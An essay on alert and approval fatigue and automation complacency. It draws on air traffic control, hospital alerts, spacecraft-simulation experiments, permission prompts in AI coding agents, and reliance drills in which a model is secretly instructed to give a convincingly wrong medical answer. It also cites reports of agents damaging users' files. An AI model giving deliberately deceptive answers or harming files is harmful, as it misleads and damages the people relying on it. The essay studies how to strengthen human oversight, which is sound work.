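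Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert came. They were already watching the traffic, so the alert was a second source of information. When a conflict was harder to picture from the tracks, they depended more on the alert system to warn them, but complied less with its alerts.

The result may not hold when almost every alert is false. In the data from Wickens and colleagues, roughly half the alerts were true, well above the 19% in the earlier example. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings for aircraft en route were nuisance alerts. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024), experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts in one West African airspace to be false. A controller there could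 go months without a true one.

### Overridden alerts in hospitals

The review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-interaction alerts, depending on the health system, with a median of 87%. Writers on alert fatigue, the decline in attention that comes with too many alerts, often cite such figures, but an override rate doesn't show whether clinicians have stopped reading the alerts or have read them and disagreed.

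Clinicians sometimes clearly have a reason to override an alert. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes affect how they break down common painkillers. Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts when the patient had taken such drugs before and, judging by the published counts, only 4% when the patient had not. A patient's history with a drug is useful evidence, though some clinicians may simply have been renewing a prescription.

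The override rate for these alerts stayed between 34% and 40% each year from 2020 to 2024. This is only weak evidence against alert fatigue, because 2,361 alerts spread over five years and many clinicians would be too few to cause it.

A reason can also lead to more checking. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors overrode 59.6% of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in people with kidney disease. In almost nine out of ten overrides, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. It is unclear whether they did, since they only had to choose a reason from a list.

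Comparing people who see many alerts with people who see few is a more direct way to study alert fatigue. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes research in UK hospitals where nurses who got more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than nurses who got fewer than 10. But nurses who get more alerts probably also have more or sicker patients, so their workload, rather than the alerts, could explain the difference.

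### Approval prompts in AI agents

Coding agents, AI systems that write software and run commands on a user's computer, often ask permission before they act. Each request hands a decision back to the user, though it isn't always a fallback, because the agent may ask by rule without detecting any limit. Most of the commands are harmless, so these requests show what can happen when asking for human judgement becomes routine.

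According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. That approval rate could be correct if at least 97% of the commands are safe. The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people object when they have something substantial to judge, although they may also reject a plan for reasons other than danger.

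The same announcement describes an experiment that gives stronger evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts.

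The fall from 17% to 5% looks like approval fatigue, the equivalent of alert fatigue for permission prompts. But fatigue can't be the main problem, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on. They may have already been in the habit of approving prompts, or not understood the command. They also had less to lose because they were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Anthropic used the figures to support a product change and didn't say in the announcement whether the vendor chose the moment of the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, the testers who had seen 50 prompts may have differed from the others in other ways.

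Prompts that are hard to understand are also a problem in real use. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and 31 involved prompts that showed a command but not what it would do to the files. These numbers don't measure how much riskier automatic approval is, because they leave out the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

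Reviewers also seem to examine agents' finished work less as months pass. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in each person's earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones. Comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth of people's reviews to the last. Approval of code written by humans fell over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

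Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers commented less as they approved more. This is not a strong argument, because a reviewer who finds fewer faults has less to comment on, and the researchers had no direct measure of whether the agents' code had improved.

Some users replace approval with another kind of oversight. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an earlier Anthropic study of how people use Claude Code. New users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But the interruption rate also rose with experience, from 5% to 9%. Experienced users may be watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong, which a count of approvals would miss. People who used the agent for hundreds of sessions may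 also have differed from other users from the start.

Fewer prompts don't necessarily lead to better decisions. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference. A tool that turned those approvals into a standing rule could make a careless habit permanent. They also describe Yan's experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules that users wrote themselves blocked fewer overreaching actions than case-by-case approval or an automated reviewer did. People had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions that got through.

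Anthropic's solution was to let the automated check handle most commands. If it blocks three commands in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user. This is a true fallback, and its prompts should be warranted more often than routine ones. Anthropic's announcement gives no figures on whether people read these prompts more carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) still leaves for future research the hypothesis that developers review requests less closely as they receive more of them.

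### Where a fallback differs from an alarm

An operator can ignore an alarm, but a fallback that stops the work forces someone to respond. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, studied 123,914 prescriptions that a rule-based system had flagged at a hospital in Shanghai. Doctors could ignore a reminder. After a warning, they had to revise the prescription or write down a reason for keeping it, and after a mandatory stop they had to revise it.

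| Type of flag | Flagged prescriptions | Not issued |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 52,146 | 0.99% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory stop | 3,427 | 96.91% |

The hospital did not assign the types at random, and the mandatory stops may have covered the most serious problems. Even so, a gap this large is hard to explain without the rules. The figures don't show that every stopped prescription was wrong, or that doctors thought harder about the ones they had to change.

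A fallback that stops the work forces people to respond, but they may do so without paying attention. Permission prompts also stop the agent, and most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous one. People can also turn the stops off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. When fallbacks stop the work, the cry-wolf effect may therefore lead people to make hasty decisions or disable safeguards rather than ignore warnings.

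In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, a green or red flash after every trial showed students whether they had responded correctly. Users rarely get such feedback on a fallback, so an expert who finds a case simple could think the fallback was unnecessary, even though the system would have got the case wrong.

The alarm research applies most directly to fallbacks that users can ignore. When Claude Fable 5 passes a request to a weaker model, the user still gets an answer and doesn't have to act on the notice. A user who has seen many unnecessary notices may stop checking whether the weaker model got the answer right. The research applies less directly to a car that hands back the steering, because the driver has to take over.

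## How failures and returns to manual work can strengthen oversight

A system that almost never fails can make people careless, just as frequent false alarms can. Someone who has accepted 500 correct diagnoses in a row has little reason to read the next one closely and may well accept it even if it is wrong. Researchers call it complacency when people check a system less than its real error rate warrants, and a visible failure may correct it.

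Checking an aid's work less often can be reasonable. Suppose the aid is wrong once in 1,000 cases, a check takes 30 seconds and always catches the error, and a missed error takes an hour to repair. Each check saves an average of 3.6 seconds of repair work, which is less than the time it takes, so skipping it is sensible. If a missed error takes ten hours to repair, each check saves an average of 36 seconds and is worth doing. When a failure makes people check more, the extra checking is therefore worthwhile only if they were checking too little before.

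According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, complacency occurs when several tasks compete for people's attention. Both experts and beginners are prone to it. Simple practice doesn't cure it, which is unsurprising if most of that practice is with a system that works.

### Two feedback loops

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes two feedback loops. In one, correct advice from an aid leads a person to trust it more and check it less. Checking less usually does no harm, because the aid is usually right, and this encourages her to check even less. In the other, wrong advice lowers her trust and she checks more. The researchers expected failures to have a much stronger effect than correct advice.

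The researchers tested this with 88 engineering students who supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system while doing two smaller tasks. When a valve jammed or a sensor broke, an automated aid diagnosed the fault and, once the student confirmed the diagnosis, repaired it. Before confirming, students could check the diagnosis by clicking on gauges, which each showed a reading for ten seconds. The researchers told all the students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and instructed them to always check it.

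The aid gave every student a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. For half of them, it had also misdiagnosed the first fault. Students received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before the final one. The table shows how many students followed the final diagnosis.

| | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| After 5 correct diagnoses | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| After 20 correct diagnoses | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
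| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

One earlier failure cut the share of students who followed the wrong diagnosis by about three quarters. Manzey and colleagues report that this difference is significant (p < .03), but an exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives a p-value of about .05. Almost all of the benefit came from the half-hour sessions with 5 correct diagnoses. In the two-hour sessions with 20 correct diagnoses, the groups differed by one student. The benefit may have faded in the longer sessions, or the difference between session lengths may be due to chance, since a few students account for the whole pattern.

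The difference in checking was clearer. In the two-hour sessions, students who had seen the early failure looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis. The others looked at 92.0%, so they skipped about three times as many necessary readings. The gap lasted the whole two hours, and the extra checking didn't measurably slow students down.

Trust followed a different course. *Misuse of automation*, an earlier paper by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey on the same experiment, reports that trust dropped sharply after the early failure, was still low after five correct diagnoses, and then climbed slowly. The researchers estimate that students needed about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one wrong one, and they take this as evidence that failures affect trust more than successes do. Such a strong response needn't be an overreaction. If someone thinks an aid is right 95% of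 the time, the Beta-Bernoulli rule also requires 19 successes to make up for one failure.

The students kept checking after much of their trust had returned, which is close to ideal for oversight. The drivers in Ebinger and colleagues' simulator, however, went back to their videos while their trust was still low. The tasks may explain the difference. The students had learned to check each diagnosis before every repair, while the drivers had to keep watching a road where nothing was usually wrong.

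The evidence that success makes people check less is weaker. Among students who had seen no failure, trust rose over the first 15 correct diagnoses, but their checking of necessary readings did not fall significantly. Students were also no more likely to follow the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after 5. In a companion experiment with 56 students, those with an aid reduced their checking over time only for readings that were useful but not essential. Molloy and Parasuraman's finding that people caught fewer failures late in a session is better support for this loop. Two hours may also be too short to detect a decline in checking, since Manzey and colleagues point out that such effects usually develop over months or years.

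### Failures during training

In these experiments, the first failure came during the work. At a real plant that could mean an accident, so it would be safer for operators to experience a first failure in training.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tried this with 24 students in a similar spacecraft simulation, excluding one from the analysis. They warned all the students that the aid might fail. During training, the aid caught all ten faults for half of the students but gave no alarm for two of the ten for the other half. The experimenter made sure that the second group noticed these failures.

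In the test that followed, the aid caught nine faults in a row and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard that failures were possible, 80% (about 8 of 10) overlooked that fault until the system was in an extremely critical state, compared with 18% (about 2 of 11) of those who had seen failures in training. With such small groups, the exact size of the difference is uncertain, but chance is an unlikely explanation for it (p < .01). The students who had seen failures had also been looking at more readings while no alarm was on, about 19 a minute compared with 14.

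When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, similar shares of the two groups overlooked it (22% and 18%). The untrained students had apparently learned as much from one real failure as the others had from training. This suggests that a few failures are enough to improve oversight, at least for an afternoon, and that training is useful mostly because people meet their first failure there rather than in real use. It also suggests that a warning is a poor substitute for experiencing a failure, because both groups had been warned.

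However, the training helped only with the kind of failure that students had practised. At the end of the test, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of all students followed it, with no difference between the groups. When checking earlier diagnoses, both groups had looked at only about 60% of the relevant readings. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, wrong diagnoses in training led people to check later diagnoses more thoroughly, but not to watch the system more closely while the alarm was silent.

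Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include a failure of each function that people depend on. For a tool that answers some cases and returns others to manual work, that would mean practising with errors the tool doesn't detect as well as with fallbacks. Practising with fallbacks alone might teach people that the tool always falls back when it can't handle a case.

### Giving the task back for a while

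People can also start paying attention again without seeing a failure. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996), participants flew a simulated aircraft for three 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel manually while automation handled the engine gauges, and they had to notice when the automation failed. They noticed few of the failures in the first 40 minutes.

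Everyone in one group then took over the engine gauges for ten minutes. In another group, only those who had been monitoring poorly did so. When the automation took over again for the remaining 40 minutes, both groups caught significantly more failures. The people chosen for poor monitoring would probably have improved somewhat anyway, because bad spells tend to end, but this can't explain the improvement in the group where everyone took over.

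Ten minutes of manual work in a 90-minute session is therefore enough to help for some of the next 40 minutes, but the reason is less clear. Participants may have relearned what a faulty gauge looks like, or the change of routine may have made them more alert. The comparison groups left the gauges to the automation throughout, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. The difference matters in practice because a short break, which would be easier to arrange than manual work, would be enough if people only need a change.

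A planned return to manual work resembles an unnecessary fallback, since the automation could have continued in both cases. Unnecessary fallbacks might therefore help if they give people enough work to stay familiar with the task. But most fallbacks hand back only a single case, often at an inconvenient moment. Unlike ten planned minutes of manual work at the gauges, many also leave the user wondering what went wrong.

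Manual work can also help maintain skills. In the companion experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students worked by hand, then with an aid for two hours, then by hand again. Those whose aid had only diagnosed faults or recommended actions were better at keeping the oxygen level in range than at the start. Those whose aid had also carried out the repairs were slightly worse. The researchers describe the evidence as weak, but losing skills would matter because a fallback is safe only if the person who receives the case can still do the work.

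### Looking without seeing

In the same companion experiment, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis after 18 correct ones, and 18 of the 42 students who had an aid followed it. Of the 14 students working without an aid, 13 identified the fault correctly. Eleven of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, so a failure to check does not explain their mistake.

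Students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, presumably because the readings didn't fit the diagnosis, while students who missed it spent their usual time.

In the larger experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and asked the student what the readings had shown. Of the 11 students who had accepted it, 6 had skipped some of the necessary readings and 5 had looked at all of them. Four of those 5 could not correctly report what they had seen. Three remembered a normal flow of nitrogen when it had been much lower. The remaining student knew that the readings contradicted the aid but couldn't clearly explain why he had followed it anyway. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, 73 remembered all the necessary readings they had checked.

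Manzey and colleagues think that the four students looked without taking anything in. The students' memories could instead have changed afterwards to fit the decision, since the aid's diagnosis implied a normal nitrogen flow. The timing in the companion experiment favours inattention, because someone who had noticed a contradiction would probably have paused over it.

Either way, people can check more without overseeing the system better. A supervisor who judged these students by their clicks would have found no fault with them. A system that makes users open a source or tick a box before accepting an answer may have the same weakness, since it can ensure that they look but not that they compare what they see with the system's answer. Asking people to write down a reading before they see the diagnosis might work better, but these experiments didn't test that.

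Researchers who study AI errors don't always measure whether people check an answer separately from how well they judge it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts earlier studies by whether they measured skepticism, verification or reliance. Some measured only reliance, such as one that gave people a language model's faulty advice on law-school admission problems. A participant who accepts a wrong answer in such a study may not have checked it, or may have checked it badly. People who don't check need more time or a stronger reason to do so, while people who check badly need better evidence or more knowledge of the subject.

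### Planted errors and reliance drills

Organisations can also create failures on purpose. Airport security services do this with software that inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag, then shows the screener whether she spotted it. Real weapons are so rare that screeners would otherwise get little practice at finding them.

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes something similar for AI advice. In a reliance drill, an organisation secretly makes an AI system perform worse and observes whether users notice. The drill is meant to find people who follow advice on problems they would solve better alone, so the planted mistake has to be one the user could have avoided without help.

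A language model can produce such mistakes itself. In one of their examples, a hidden instruction tells a model to answer a medical question wrongly and as convincingly as possible. The question describes a woman whose heart sound points to a hole between the heart's upper chambers. The model answers that she has a narrowed valve instead and gives a short, plausible reason.

Before a drill, the organisation chooses the type of mistake to introduce and judges whether it can stop the exercise before anyone gets hurt. Hunter and colleagues suggest that managers avoid running drills during emergencies and that some doctors have the power to suspend drills. In fields such as nuclear command, they would allow drills only in a separate training environment. Afterwards, the organisation corrects any harm and explains the exercise to the people who took part. Someone who missed the mistake first gets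 a warning, then a training course if the problem continues.

The proposal draws on phishing simulations, in which companies send their own employees fake scam emails. Hunter and colleagues recognise that organisations may want evidence that drills are worth the cost, and suggest experiments that could provide it. They also expect side effects. Employees may become anxious about being tricked, start rejecting good advice, or switch to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor.

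A warning after a missed error could persuade someone who hadn't checked the evidence to do so next time, but it does little for someone who looked at all of it and saw nothing wrong. A drill would be more useful if the people running it also recorded what each participant looked at and asked what they saw, as in the spacecraft experiment.

Individual results are also unreliable. A careful reviewer who catches 90% of planted errors has a 65% chance of missing at least one over ten drills, so a rule that flags people after a single miss would soon flag most careful reviewers. A reviewer who catches 8 out of 10 could have a true rate from about 44% to 97%. Results for a whole team are more informative. If the team catches 80 out of 100, its true rate is probably between 71% and 87%.

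Planted errors can distort people's view of the system too. Suppose an AI is wrong in 1 of every 1,000 answers and a reviewer reads 100 answers a day. She comes across a real error about once every ten days. Planting one error a day would add ten more over the same period, and if nobody told her which were planted, she would think the AI about 11 times as error-prone as it is. Telling her afterwards corrects her estimate, but she still has reason to check, because each answer she reviews is 11 times as likely to be wrong as it would be without the planted errors.

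Anthropic's research vendor planted dangerous commands among permission prompts, which measured how well people were checking. A full reliance drill would also involve telling the testers who approved a dangerous command what they had done and seeing whether they caught the next one.

### What exposure costs and how long it lasts

Returning work to people usually means doing it less well for a time. In the companion experiment, students with an aid got almost all of their diagnoses right at the first attempt, while students without one got about 91% right over the same period. Diagnosing 100 faults without the aid would therefore produce about nine extra mistakes. That is reasonable if the mistakes are easy to correct, but harder to justify if a wrong repair could injure someone.

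Distrust might also spread to functions that work well. Bahner and colleagues found no sign of this: students who had seen missed alarms checked diagnoses no more than the others did. They contrast this with an earlier study by Muir and Moray, in which distrust spread between separate functions of a system. In Dhuliawala and colleagues' betting game, confident errors on one type of question also made people more cautious about another. Perhaps the students in the spacecraft study could easily see that raising an alarm and diagnosing a fault were separate functions. A chatbot answers every question in the same window and tone, so a planted error about tax law might well make users doubt its advice on grammar.

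Training designers face a trade-off. If a failure lowers people's trust only in the function that failed, they keep their justified trust in the others, but training has to show them a failure in each function. If the loss of trust spreads, a single failure could make people check everything more, including parts of the system that don't need it.

How often people need exposure to failures remains largely unknown, because these experiments lasted hours. One early failure kept people checking at a high rate through two hours and 20 correct diagnoses, though it may not have prevented mistakes for that long. Two missed alarms in training still helped after nine correct alarms. A hospital couldn't use these results to decide whether to run a drill every week or every year.

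The flight simulation suggests an alternative to a fixed schedule. In one group, only participants who had been monitoring poorly went back to managing the gauges manually. An organisation could do the same by planting a few errors throughout the year and giving a team more training or manual work when its catch rate falls. The planted errors would also show how quickly the benefit fades in that job.
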